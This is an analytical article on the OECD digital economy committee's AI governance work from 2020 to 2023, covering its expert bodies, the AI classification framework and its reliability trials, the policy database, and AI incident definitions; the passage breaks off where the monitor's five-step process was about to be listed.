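# The OECD's digital economy committee and AI governance, 2020 to 2023

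## The committee and the bodies that did its AI work

The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), which changed its name in 2024, dealt with digital technology at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It mainly produces analysis, compares national policies, and writes standards that governments promise to follow. In 2019 CDEP drafted the first intergovernmental principles on artificial intelligence. From 2020 to 2023 it tried to make them usable for officials by developing an online observatory of AI policies, a scheme for describing AI systems, a monitor of AI incidents, and analysis for the G7 group of large economies. None of this is legally binding, so the work tests how much shared definitions and data can achieve on their own.

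### A committee of governments

Member governments set the committee up in 1982 as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. It became CDEP in 2014, according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), and the Digital Policy Committee in 2024. Member countries and some partner countries nominate its delegates. Four outside groups, representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, join the discussions, but governments make the decisions. Delegates met twice a year during "CDEP weeks", when the committee's working parties also met.

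The committee mostly produces reports. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, drafts a text, and the delegates comment on it. The committee then approves and "declassifies" it, making the internal paper public. It can do this by written procedure, without meeting, as it did on 13 January 2022 for the scheme for describing AI systems that the OECD (2022) published that February.

CDEP can only propose a standard. The OECD Council, where member countries' ambassadors sit with the European Commission, decides whether to adopt it, and the OECD's founding convention normally requires every member to agree. CDEP proposed the AI standard, and ministers meeting as the Council adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

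An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Council Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out. CDEP's reports rank lower still, since no government signs up to them. A non-binding text is easier to accept, however, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, drew its own AI principles from the OECD's within about a month.

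The Recommendation contains ten principles, five of which concern the people who build and run AI systems. The systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent enough that people harmed by a decision can challenge it. They should also stay robust and safe throughout their life, and somebody should be accountable for them. The other five principles are for governments, which should invest in research, foster the data and infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules while allowing controlled experiments, prepare workers, and co-operate across borders. The passage on co-operation includes a request for "internationally comparable metrics" and evidence of progress, and much of CDEP's work after 2020 responds to that request.

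It is less certain whether governments used the committee's work. The OECD's evaluators, who covered the years 2009 to 2020, rated the direct policy impact of its products as "moderate" on their quantitative measure, although the policymakers they interviewed were more positive. The evaluators also found that fewer delegates were coming from national capitals than in the three years before 2009. This is a bigger problem for a body without legal force, because it has few other ways to get its work to the people who write a country's AI policy if they don't attend.

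The committee exerted some of its influence through other groups of governments. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who chaired CDEP, had led the G20's digital economy talks in 2019. In an interview for a book on OECD committees and their chairs, he called the OECD the "major knowledge partner" of the G7 and G20.

Three other bodies worked on AI with or alongside CDEP: an advisory network of experts (ONE AI), a working party of officials (AIGO), and a separate coalition of governments, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which had its secretariat at the OECD. They had many people in common and are easy to confuse.

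| Body | Who sat on it | Who chose them | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEP | Government delegates, with four outside groups taking part | Governments of member and partner countries | Which reports to approve and publish; which standards to propose to the Council; which AI bodies to create beneath it |
| ONE AI, from February 2020 | Experts from ministries, companies, universities, unions, civil society and international organisations | Governments and the four outside groups made nominations; co-chairs and OECD staff invited others | Nothing official; it advised |
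| AIGO, from March 2022 | Mainly national officials in charge of AI policy | Governments of member and partner countries | The direction of CDEP's AI programme |
| GPAI, June 2020 to July 2024 | Ministers and officials on a council; individual experts in working groups | Each government sent its own representatives; the council appointed the experts | Its own projects, budget and membership, usually by a two-thirds vote |

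### The expert network

CDEP agreed in July 2019 to create the OECD Network of Experts on AI. It modelled the network on the informal expert group that had scoped the Principles, an approach it judged a success. The network first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, and the second day was also the launch of the observatory, OECD.AI. According to the OECD's record of the meeting (OECD, 2020), representatives of 30 countries and the European Commission attended, along with the four outside groups and bodies such as UNESCO and the World Bank. Adam Murray of the US State Department chaired the meeting. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, presented the company's approach to GPT-2.

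CDEP's priorities for the network that year were a way to classify AI systems, practical guidance on the five values, and guidance on the five recommendations to governments. Three subgroups were to propose reports to the committee by the end of 2020.

The OECD's published terms of reference for its expert groups date from July 2024, so some details may have differed in the first years. A member country may nominate up to two experts to each group. The group's co-chairs decide whether to invite them, and can bring in others for specialised knowledge or balance. Membership lasts one year and is renewable. The OECD pays members no fee and covers travel costs only in unusual cases. The work takes only around two and a half hours a month, and most meetings are online, but a ministry or a large technology company can spare staff for unpaid work more easily than a small charity can. The rules partly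 allow for this by letting the secretariat look for people from under-represented groups.

The same rules define two levels of agreement. "Full" consensus exists when nobody in the group speaks against a text at its last meetings or through official channels. "Rough" consensus exists when only a minority disagrees and a broad majority agrees, with a broad majority defined as at least half the participants plus one. A group of 40 could therefore send up a text over the objections of 19. If a group reaches neither level, the secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally. An expert group's agreement has no official force, because the group cannot issue guidance on the OECD's behalf and governments must still approve its drafts.

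### The working party, and the other AIGO

Two bodies have used the name AIGO. The first was the expert group that scoped the Principles between 2018 and February 2019. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired CDEP, led it. Its members included officials, staff from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, researchers from Harvard and MIT, and trade unionists, according to the OECD's list of participants.

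The second AIGO is the Working Party on AI Governance, which CDEP created in early 2022 by making the ONE AI group on national AI policies an official OECD body. That group, rather than the first AIGO, was its direct predecessor. It had been at work since February 2020 and had published a report on countries' progress in June 2021. "AIGO" refers to the expert group in OECD papers from 2020, but to the working party by 2023.

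Officials and company engineers have much the same standing in an expert group, and neither can commit the OECD to anything. Governments nominate the members of the working party, who are mostly the officials responsible for AI policy at home. According to the OECD's summary, the working party's mandate is to oversee and direct the committee's AI programme. This includes analysing national AI policies, working on impact assessment and foresight, supervising the observatory's data work, and helping non-member countries apply OECD standards.

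The experts became advisers to this body. In March 2022, Wyckoff, then head of the OECD's science and technology directorate, described the new structure in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (2022) as one formal working party supported by three expert groups, which covered classification and risk, tools and accountability, and computing power. When a new group on the future of AI first met in 2023, its members received a proposed vision for their work that already reflected AIGO's feedback, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023).

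Governments already had final approval before 2022, because CDEP decided what to publish, but the committee also had to deal with 5G, big data and the rest of the digital economy. The working party placed governments' own AI specialists between the experts and CDEP, where they could influence the questions the experts studied as well as approve the results. It also gave the officials who run AI policy a reason to attend, after the evaluators had identified their attendance as a weakness.

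Outsiders continued to take part. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a campaign and research group, had been an invited expert in the first AIGO. She attended the eighth session of the second AIGO as a delegate in March 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024).

Juraj Čorba of Slovakia chaired the working party by mid-2024. His OECD profile, *Juraj Čorba*, describes him as an expert at Slovakia's informatisation ministry who had led the country's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act. In a note on its own future, GPAI (2024) listed the other members of the working party's bureau, or steering group: Canada, Colombia, Germany, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Slovenia, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

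### A partnership the OECD hosted but did not own

GPAI came from outside the OECD. Canada and France conceived it during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019. It began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The founding members wanted research and applied projects that would "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI", according to their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

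A secretariat at the OECD in Paris served the governments by preparing meetings of the council and the steering committee, handling applications for membership and running elections. Two centres of expertise supported the experts' working groups. The centre in Montréal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the centre in Paris, at the French research institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

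GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) kept the secretariat out of the technical and substantive parts of the experts' work. Members paid for the secretariat in equal shares, and every publication had to carry a disclaimer saying that GPAI was separate from the OECD. Experts had more formal power in GPAI than in ONE AI. They held six of the twelve seats on the steering committee, which drew up the work plan, and they alone were responsible for what their working groups published.

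The OECD hosted GPAI but did not control it. In *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, a blog post from the day of the kick-off meeting, the OECD argued that technical projects and policy work need each other. GPAI's pilots and experiments would strengthen the evidence behind OECD policy analysis, and OECD data would inform GPAI's projects. The OECD was promoting a body it hosted, and no project yet existed. The rules also left the link between the two rather weak, limiting it to the OECD's seat as permanent observer, its invitations to the working groups, and updates from the GPAI secretariat to CDEP and AIGO.

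The obvious objection to having both GPAI and ONE AI was that their work overlapped. By 2024 many of the same governments were supporting both networks of unpaid experts. GPAI had groups on responsible AI and data governance, while ONE AI had groups on risk and accountability and on data and privacy. Some ONE AI members had sat in GPAI's groups from the beginning. GPAI's terms of reference addressed the overlap by giving it the task of applying the Principles rather than developing high-level norms or policy. They also required each working group to invite the OECD, expressly to avoid duplicating the OECD's programme. This division is reasonable on paper, but a report on responsible AI could both apply the Principles and develop norms.

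GPAI also looked narrow, because its founders did not include China or any African country. Supporters could answer that a coalition built on human rights and democratic values has to turn some countries away. The OECD argued that GPAI widened support for the values in the AI Principles, because a country had to commit to those values to join, even if it had never adhered to the Recommendation. GPAI's experts also did not have to be nationals of member countries. GPAI's ministers welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye as new members in November 2022, in a declaration that ActuIA reproduced. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 members before the merger with the OECD's programme. Six of them were outside the OECD, and Senegal was the only African member.

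### The merger of 2024

The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a new one that year, so they extended the old one for six months. A working group of members then presented two options: keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI programme under GPAI's name. The members chose the merger, and India, as chair, announced it at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024.

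The members largely conceded that there was overlap. The note they approved lists "reducing costs and duplication" as a purpose of the merger and refers to "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". It combines ONE AI and GPAI's experts into one community. It also cuts the annual fee from €54,000 to €20,000, and only for members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget.

The merger expanded GPAI from 28 countries to 44, in addition to the EU, but it brought in no countries that were new to the AI Principles. All 16 new members belonged to the OECD and had already adhered to them. The admission rules also became stricter. Previously, two-thirds of the members could admit a country, and an applicant could endorse the text of the Principles without adhering to the Recommendation. A new member now has to adhere, and every existing member has to agree, according to the OECD's *About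 our work, partnerships and governance*. Countries outside the OECD gained equal standing with OECD members within the partnership, although its budget is still part of the OECD's.

The experts lost influence, much as they had in 2022. They now attend the Plenary, the main decision-making body, as observers. The new steering group takes no decisions, and a report can carry the GPAI name only if the Plenary approves it. The expert centres, which by then included a third in Tokyo, can still run their own projects, but only under a separate "affiliated" brand and after members have had three weeks to comment.

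Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, bringing it to 46 countries and the EU. Senegal is still the only African member. Saudi Arabia's admission is hard to reconcile with the argument that the partnership's size is due to its values test, which requires applicants to show a proactive role in advancing AI "grounded in human rights". When ministers met in New Delhi that month, with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs, the projects GPAI (2026) listed included the OECD.AI policy database, the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a policy toolkit for governments. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* reports that the OECD has since released the toolkit under GPAI's name.

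## The framework for classifying AI systems

One of the first things CDEP wanted from its expert network was a way to classify AI systems. Governments were starting to write rules for "AI", a term that covers a virtual assistant, a self-driving car and an algorithm that recommends videos to children. The car needs crash tests, which would be pointless for the other two, while limits on what children see matter mainly for the recommender. The risks also depend on how a technology is used. Facial recognition can make a smartphone more secure but threaten people's rights elsewhere, as the OECD pointed out when it announced its classification framework.

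The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems came out on 22 February 2022. It lists 37 criteria, most with a fixed set of answers, so that officials in different countries and ministries can describe AI systems in the same terms. More than 60 experts worked on it. Their co-chairs included Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Jack Clark, who had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic. Karine Perset of the OECD secretariat led the drafting.

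### The five dimensions

The criteria fall into five groups, which the OECD calls dimensions. People & Planet covers the people who use a system and the people it affects. These are often different people, such as a bank employee who uses a credit-scoring system and the loan applicant it scores. The criteria in this dimension include how much training the users have, whether people can opt out or challenge the output, and which human rights the system could affect.

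Economic Context covers the industry, how widely the system is used, and whether a breakdown would disrupt essential services. A system doesn't count as critical just because it is used in a critical sector, so software that tracks working hours in a hospital, for example, doesn't qualify. The OECD left out military systems.

Data & Input covers where the data came from, whether it identifies particular people, and whether it is good enough for the job. AI Model covers how the system works, including whether it follows rules people wrote, patterns it found in data, or both, and whether it keeps learning once it is in use. Task & Output covers what the system does (such as recognising faces or forecasting demand), whether accepted methods exist for evaluating it, and how freely it acts on its results.

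The OECD calls this last criterion action autonomy and gives it four levels, which differ in what a human has to do before something happens. For a system that looks for bank fraud, they would work like this:

- No autonomy: the system flags a suspicious account, and an employee decides what to do about it.
- Low autonomy: the system freezes the account if an employee agrees.
- Medium autonomy: the system freezes the account unless an employee vetoes it.
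- High autonomy: the system freezes the account without involving anyone.

Most criteria come with a note that explains why they matter and refers to the OECD AI Principles. An official who learns that a system uses identifiable personal data can go straight to the principle on privacy and fairness. The framework also identifies the typical actors in each dimension, such as data collectors or model developers, which helps officials work out who should be accountable for a problem.

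The OECD also separates AI "in the lab", where a system is designed and developed, from AI "in the field", after its release. Only Data & Input, AI Model and Task & Output apply in the lab, because a system has no real users or economic role until someone deploys it. All five dimensions apply in the field. The distinction helps regulators use the lab view for rules that apply before release and the field view for monitoring afterwards. A description of a system in the field can go out of date as the system spreads to new users or learns from new data.

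### Description and risk

The OECD framework's 37 criteria describe an AI system but do not rate how dangerous it is, and no requirements follow automatically from the description. By contrast, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system's level determines what the law requires.

The framework could supply facts about an AI system, which the EU law could then use to assign a risk level. That step needs its own rules, and the OECD's launch slides, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), listed detailed rules for sorting uses of AI into the EU's four levels among the things Europe still had to work out.

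According to the OECD, people who set risk levels typically look at how serious and how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, and whether those people can avoid the system. The framework covers reach and avoidability fairly well, but seriousness and likelihood much less, since the sample checklist for human rights offers only "outcome-dependent" or "no impact" for each right. It also leaves out a company's own safeguards, so two banks using the same software could get the same description even if one had much weaker safeguards.

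### Credit scoring and GPT-3

The experts classified four systems themselves. One was a typical credit-scoring system, which recommends whether a bank should grant a loan. Another was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 can produce text for almost any purpose, so the experts classified it for a single use, creative writing.

| Criterion | Credit-scoring system | GPT-3 for creative writing |
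|---|---|---|
| Users | Amateurs (bank employees) | Amateurs |
| Who is affected | Consumers, the bank | Workers, consumers |
| Can people opt out? | No | Yes |
| Sector | Finance and insurance | Information and communication |
| Business function | Sales, customer service | Any |
| Effect on critical functions | Yes | No |
| Breadth of deployment | Broad | Narrow |
| Identifiability of personal data | Identifies individuals | Not applicable |
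| Scale of data | Small or medium | Very large |
| Type of model | Rules and data combined | Data only |
| Action autonomy | Low | Low |
| Evaluation methods available? | Yes | "TBD" |

The classification is useful for credit scoring because it lets an official see quickly that people can't avoid the system, that it uses data about identifiable individuals, and that a failure would affect an essential service. These facts point, in turn, to familiar kinds of rule: a right of appeal, data protection, and a requirement for backup arrangements.

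The comparison still isn't a risk assessment, because the experts listed equality and protection from arbitrary sentencing among the rights that both systems could affect but didn't indicate which system is the greater threat to either.

GPT-3 is harder to classify because a general-purpose model has no single answer on its users, its sector or its importance. The framework can still classify it in part, much like a system in the lab. The OECD concluded that the framework suits specific applications better than general systems, and its launch slides warned that nearly all the answers for GPT-3 depended on the application. That warning overstates the problem, because Data & Input and AI Model contain 20 of the 37 criteria, and many of those answers describe GPT-3 whatever people do with it. If GPT-3 gave medical advice, the OECD's own example of a use that needs different treatment, the sector,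 the people affected and probably the effect on critical functions would change. Its training data would still be very large and unstructured, and it would still be a proprietary model that generates new text.

Some of the experts' answers went beyond creative writing. They gave the business function as "any", mentioned business intelligence and journalism as uses, and included the quality of democratic institutions among the things GPT-3 could affect. Those answers fit the model as a whole, while "narrow" deployment and no effect on critical functions fit only the writing tool. An official who didn't notice that the form mixed the two might conclude that GPT-3 mattered very little.

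The OECD suggests that three criteria, taken together, can indicate that a system is general: the scale of the data, whether the system combines several tasks, and whether the developer supplies one model to everybody or adapts it to each customer. GPT-3's data is "very large" and it combines tasks, but the experts marked the third criterion "context-dependent". The credit-scoring system also combines tasks. All three criteria are among the 13 that users need to answer only "where objective and consistent information is available".

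A flaw in a shared model can appear in every product that uses it. The OECD recognises that a developer who trains and maintains one model for many customers is generally best placed to manage most of its risks. An official who reads a description of a single writing tool has little reason to look at that developer, which is a weakness of describing tools this way.

Some of the experts' answers are doubtful. They put credit scoring under "human language technologies", although a history of loan payments has little to do with language. They also marked the identifiability of personal data as not applicable to GPT-3, although its training data, a large sample of internet text, included people's names.

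### Whether people agree on the answers

A shared vocabulary is only useful if different people describe the same system in the same way. One question in the OECD's public consultation on the draft framework, which was open until 30 June 2021, was whether the core criteria allow people to classify systems "both consistently and reliably", according to Digital Watch's *OECD launched consultations on framework for classifying AI systems*.

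CSET had already tested an early version of the framework. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes an experiment with 361 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read short descriptions of AI systems and classified them with one of four schemes. One was a nine-item version of the OECD's framework, and the other three covered only autonomy and impact.

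With the OECD version, at least 65% of people gave the same answer in 51% of cases (a case is one item for one system). Autonomy was the weak point, because fewer than 65% of people chose the experts' rating for each of the seven systems. For Caster, a tool that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, 76% chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low. People did a little better with a scheme that replaced "high", "medium" and "low" with descriptive labels ("action", "decision" and "perception"), but they still rated autonomy consistently for only two of eight systems. The OECD kept its graded levels but added descriptions such as "human-in-the-loop".

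Specialists also disagreed about how to classify credit scoring. CSET's experts judged it non-critical, whereas the OECD's report calls it critical. The OECD's launch slides rate the system's autonomy as medium, but the report rates it as low. A low rating means a bank has to approve each decision, while a medium rating means the bank only has the chance to stop it.

Many testers also gave up. In notes for the OECD (2021), CSET reported that people who quit after reading the OECD's scheme or during their first attempt to use it made up 48% of all incomplete responses, against 10% for people who quit after reading the other schemes. CSET also raised practical questions, such as whether a hiring tool at a retail company belongs under retail or administrative services. The final framework deals with some of these points. It has a separate criterion for business function, which suits the hiring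 tool, and it covers whether users can reverse an output, which CSET thought the draft might be missing. But it has about four times as many criteria as the version testers found hard.

In a larger test, the OECD's consultation received more than 850 surveys in June 2021, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of the seven sample systems. The number per system ranged from seven, for one that finds icebergs in satellite images, to 51, for an online shopping recommender. People who finish a long technical form probably know more than average, so the results may overstate how well the framework works.

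The OECD measured how often people gave the same answer and averaged the results across the seven systems:

| Criterion | Possible answers | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability of personal data | 2 | 85% |
| Generative or discriminative model | 2 | 80% |
| Whether people can opt out | 2 | 78% |
| Risks to human rights and democratic values | 3 | 70% |
| Users' AI competency | 3 | 63% |
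| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% |
| Data quality and appropriateness | 3 | 52% |

For a question with two answers, agreement counted as "high" above 75% and "medium" above 66%. For three answers, the thresholds were 65% and 50%. Lower thresholds for three answers make sense because chance produces more agreement when there are fewer answers. With two answers, the more popular one must get at least half the votes. If seven people answered such a question by tossing coins, the more popular answer would get about 66% of the votes on average, and agreement would be "medium" or better 45% of the time.

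The OECD's main finding was that people were "significantly better" at consistently classifying People & Planet and Economic Context than the more technical dimensions. Average agreement was 69.5% for People & Planet and 71.3% for Economic Context, compared with 65.8% for Data & Input, 65.0% for AI Model and 64.0% for Task & Output. The gap between the social and technical dimensions is therefore about five percentage points, and the report contains no statistical test of it.

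The gap also depends on the number of possible answers. On questions with two, agreement averaged 74.5% for the social criteria and 75.6% for the technical ones, so the social criteria had no advantage. On questions with three, it averaged 66.6% and 58.1%. The OECD's conclusion therefore holds for the harder, three-answer questions, but "significantly better" is too strong for the results as a whole. The average for AI Model is especially unreliable because the OECD reported agreement for only three of that dimension's 11 criteria.

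Agreement can also be high on a question that many people find confusing. The question about generative models (which produce new content) and discriminative models (which sort existing data) had one of the highest agreement scores, yet 31% of respondents were unsure or left it blank.

The OECD also found that people agreed more about specific applications than about general systems. The published ratings are consistent with this. Of the 24 criteria with results, 14 had high agreement for credit scoring, seven for a voice assistant and four for the shopping recommender. The iceberg detector also reached 14, but it had only seven respondents, and small groups are more likely to reach high agreement by chance. The comparison between credit scoring, with 26 respondents, and the recommender, with 51, is more reliable, although two systems are a weak basis for generalising.

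### Use in health care and the problem of general-purpose AI

The only users named in the OECD's report are Britain's medicines regulator and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth paying for. They were adapting the framework to help sort AI technologies for assessment. In a procurement document, NICE wrote that no robust framework existed for evaluating AI in digital health, and that understanding the "building blocks" for classifying it was an important step.

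The OECD's launch slides call the framework "pivotal" to new evidence standards in the UK health sector and report that it ranked as the most complete of 21 candidates for this purpose. NICE did extend its standards to AI in August 2022, according to Citeline's *UK's NICE Outlines Standards That AI and Data-Driven Medtech Should Meet*. However, the praise came from the OECD's own event, and Viknesh Sounderajah of Imperial College London, who contributed to the OECD's report, also co-wrote *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, on the extension of NICE's standards, with Unsworth and colleagues.

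The health version also needed items that the general framework lacks, such as clinical liability and a plan for managing changes after deployment. That fits one of the OECD's stated aims, to give each sector a base for its own more detailed list, but it is weaker evidence that officials can use the 37 criteria without changes.

The OECD planned to follow the framework with a method for assessing risk. Its experts were to choose the relevant criteria, decide how to combine them, and test the result on systems with clearly different levels of risk, using the OECD's planned records of AI incidents for calibration. Work on risk continued in the expert network, which had a group on risk and accountability by 2024. Combining the criteria is the difficult part, because someone has to decide how much weight to give, say, a missing opt-out relative to a high level of autonomy. A risk score would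 also reflect the disagreements from the trial, where autonomy and data quality, both very important to risk, were among the criteria that people agreed on least.

General-purpose models have become a practical problem for the framework's best-known users. The NICE-funded report *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) examines how NICE's methods and evidence requirements may need to change for the most advanced AI. The OECD has also introduced a test version of its AI Capability Indicators, which start from what AI can do instead of where people use it.

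AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf, are also hard to classify because the framework gives each system a single autonomy level. An agent might read a user's files without asking, ask permission before it sends an email, and stop asking once the user changes a setting. An official could assign one of the four levels to each action, but a single rating for the agent would hide the differences. The OECD's experts partly anticipated this problem in 2022, when they described a composite AI system as essentially a network of agents and warned that a single developer can't plan and test the whole network. But they attached the warning to an optional criterion.

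## The observatory's records of national policies and AI incidents

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory is a public website where officials can look up what other governments are doing about AI. The OECD launched it in February 2020, at the expert network's first meeting, to help countries put the AI Principles into practice. In VentureBeat's *OECD on AI Policy Observatory launch*, Audrey Plonk of the OECD said the organisation could have left the Principles "on the shelf", but wanted to give data to people who could use it. In remarks that the OECD published after the launch, Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, welcomed the site because officials need to cite what other countries do when they discuss a policy inside government.

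The European Commission was a partner from the start. It had run its own monitoring service, AI Watch, since December 2018, and EU countries had promised to write national AI strategies. The Commission and the OECD agreed to keep their information consistent and began by building a joint database of national strategies and policies. At the launch, the database held more than 300 of them from nearly 60 countries, according to the European Commission (2020).

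The observatory's other main record, the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), launched in 2023 and collects news reports of harm involving AI. Unlike the policy database, which depends mostly on what governments choose to report about themselves, AIM does not need governments to co-operate, but it misses incidents that journalists have not covered.

### What governments report about themselves

Each country can appoint one or more "national contact points", officials who enter its policies through an online survey. The survey covers which bodies co-ordinate AI policy, what the government is doing about the OECD's five recommendations to governments, and how it is handling ethical problems such as unfairness. For each initiative, the official picks at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or a regulation, and answers questions about its budget, any private funding, and whether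 anyone has evaluated it. Under guidance that the OECD updated in February 2023, officials who can't answer a mandatory question should leave it blank and contact the secretariat.

*State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), the June 2021 report on countries' progress, relied heavily on the database, which the OECD described as holding over 600 initiatives. It combined the database with 24 case studies that the expert group on national policies had discussed, and used both to sort countries' approaches. Some governments put an existing ministry in charge of their AI strategy, while others created a new office. Many set up expert advisory groups or ethics bodies. Most countries had guidelines for trustworthy AI that largely matched the OECD's Principles. Policies on AI's broader effects on the labour market were at a very early stage.

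The report has useful examples for officials designing an AI office or a public consultation. Chile, for instance, held 69 regional workshops and 15 webinars, and the webinars drew more than 7,000 people. The report is weaker evidence of which policies work, because governments supplied much of the information and their delegates commented on the draft. Galindo-Romero and colleagues also found that only a few governments, including those of Canada, Germany and Singapore, had issued annual reports to evaluate their AI strategies. Even these can be hard to interpret. Germany's 2019 report listed figures on publications, patent applications and new AI start-ups, all of which might have grown without a strategy.

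Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, examined the database itself in CIGI's *Building Trust in AI* (2023). CIGI is the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. She called OECD.AI the world's best source on public policies for AI, but also found many errors. On 25 August 2022 the database listed 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the EU. Thirty entries were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Governments said they had evaluated 48 of these, so she looked for the evaluations:

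| What Aaronson found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| An "evaluation" with no methodology, which she counted as in progress | 3 |
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report that did not assess whether the initiative had met its goals | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A Japanese document she could not translate effectively | 1 |

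Even if the Japanese document was a real evaluation, governments could support only five of their 48 claims. Aaronson could read four of the evaluations and judged them useful and credible, though not completely independent.

OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. They also said that contact points may not know everything their country's agencies are doing. Aaronson answered that some programmes were decades old, including a Belgian research centre that began work in 1984. A programme's newness is a fair reason for a government not to have evaluated it yet, but it doesn't explain why officials ticked "evaluated" 27 times without linking to anything.

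Her inference that few initiatives were directly about trustworthy AI is less convincing. She based it on their titles, only 41 of which contained "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical". The OECD counted 170 initiatives under its principles for trustworthy AI, including Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whose title contains none of those words.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how active a government is, because some contact points report everything and others much less. Colombia and Turkey were among the countries with the most entries, although neither is a leading producer of AI research.

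The OECD has since replaced the database with the Policy Navigator, which covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. According to the OECD, each entry now shows when it was last updated, so users can at least spot old information. The OECD's own analysts also add and edit entries. For example, one entry from OECD (2025) lists a national contact point as its author and an analyst as its latest editor. The record therefore depends less on how much time contact points have, but analysts still can't add links to evaluations where none have been carried out.

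### From a tracker to a definition

In March 2022 the OECD talked about a "Global AI Incident Tracker" with companies in Singapore, including Google, Microsoft, the ride-hailing firm Grab and several banks. Workshops that summer discussed what the tracker should count. Participants warned that it can be hard to prove an AI system caused a harm, and that compulsory reporting could discourage companies from admitting to near misses. The secretariat took a plan for a common reporting system to the working party, AIGO, in November 2022, and a new expert group on incidents started in January 2023.

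*Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) compared how other fields, from aviation to nuclear power, define incidents. Nearly every definition started with harm, but the definitions differed on which harms count and how to grade them. CDEP approved the paper on 12 October 2023, and the OECD published it on 27 October.

The OECD probably released the test version of its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) in the last days of October or the first days of November 2023. Its undated announcement puts the release in the same week as the paper's publication, and Digital Watch's *OECD releases AI Incidents Monitor to address AI challenges with evidence-based policies* places it soon after the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI companies. AIM was therefore collecting incidents before the OECD had settled what an incident was. This was partly deliberate,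 because the OECD wanted real cases as a "reality check" on the definition.

The final definitions followed in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The four kinds of harm are broader than they first appear:

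| Harm | What the OECD includes |
|---|---|
| Injury or harm to people's health | Psychological harm |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | In some countries, disruption of financial or electoral systems |
| Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Hate speech, disinformation, damage to a person's reputation, some copyright violations |
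| Harm to property, communities or the environment | Financial losses, damage to an organisation's reputation |

An incident is "serious" if, for example, somebody dies. A serious incident becomes a "disaster" if it disrupts a community so badly that the community may struggle to cope using its own resources.

The definitions work well for a clear injury. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This is a serious AI incident even though the human safety driver wasn't watching the road, because the definitions include harm to which an AI system contributes only indirectly.

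Near misses count as hazards. Suppose several driverless cars enter a construction closure on a freeway without hitting anything or hurting anyone. Under the OECD's 2022 draft, this would have been a near miss only if luck, rather than a safety measure, had prevented the harm, so an official would have had to work out why nobody was hurt. The 2024 definition is easier to apply because it only requires that the event could plausibly have led to harm. Someone could still argue that the cars disrupted critical infrastructure by interfering with the closure, which would make the event an incident.

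The OECD's experts note that a developer could cause harm before releasing a model if it breaks copyright law by training on protected material. These cases are harder to classify because developers and copyright holders often disagree about whether the training was legal. If a newspaper sues a developer, the training is an incident if the newspaper is right, but otherwise may not count as one. The answer could also differ between countries, because the definition refers to "the applicable law". An earlier draft had the word "allegedly" in brackets, which would have let officials record such a case before a court ruled on it, but the final definition leaves the word out.

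### How AIM finds incidents

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The current process, which the OECD introduced in November 2024, has five steps, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

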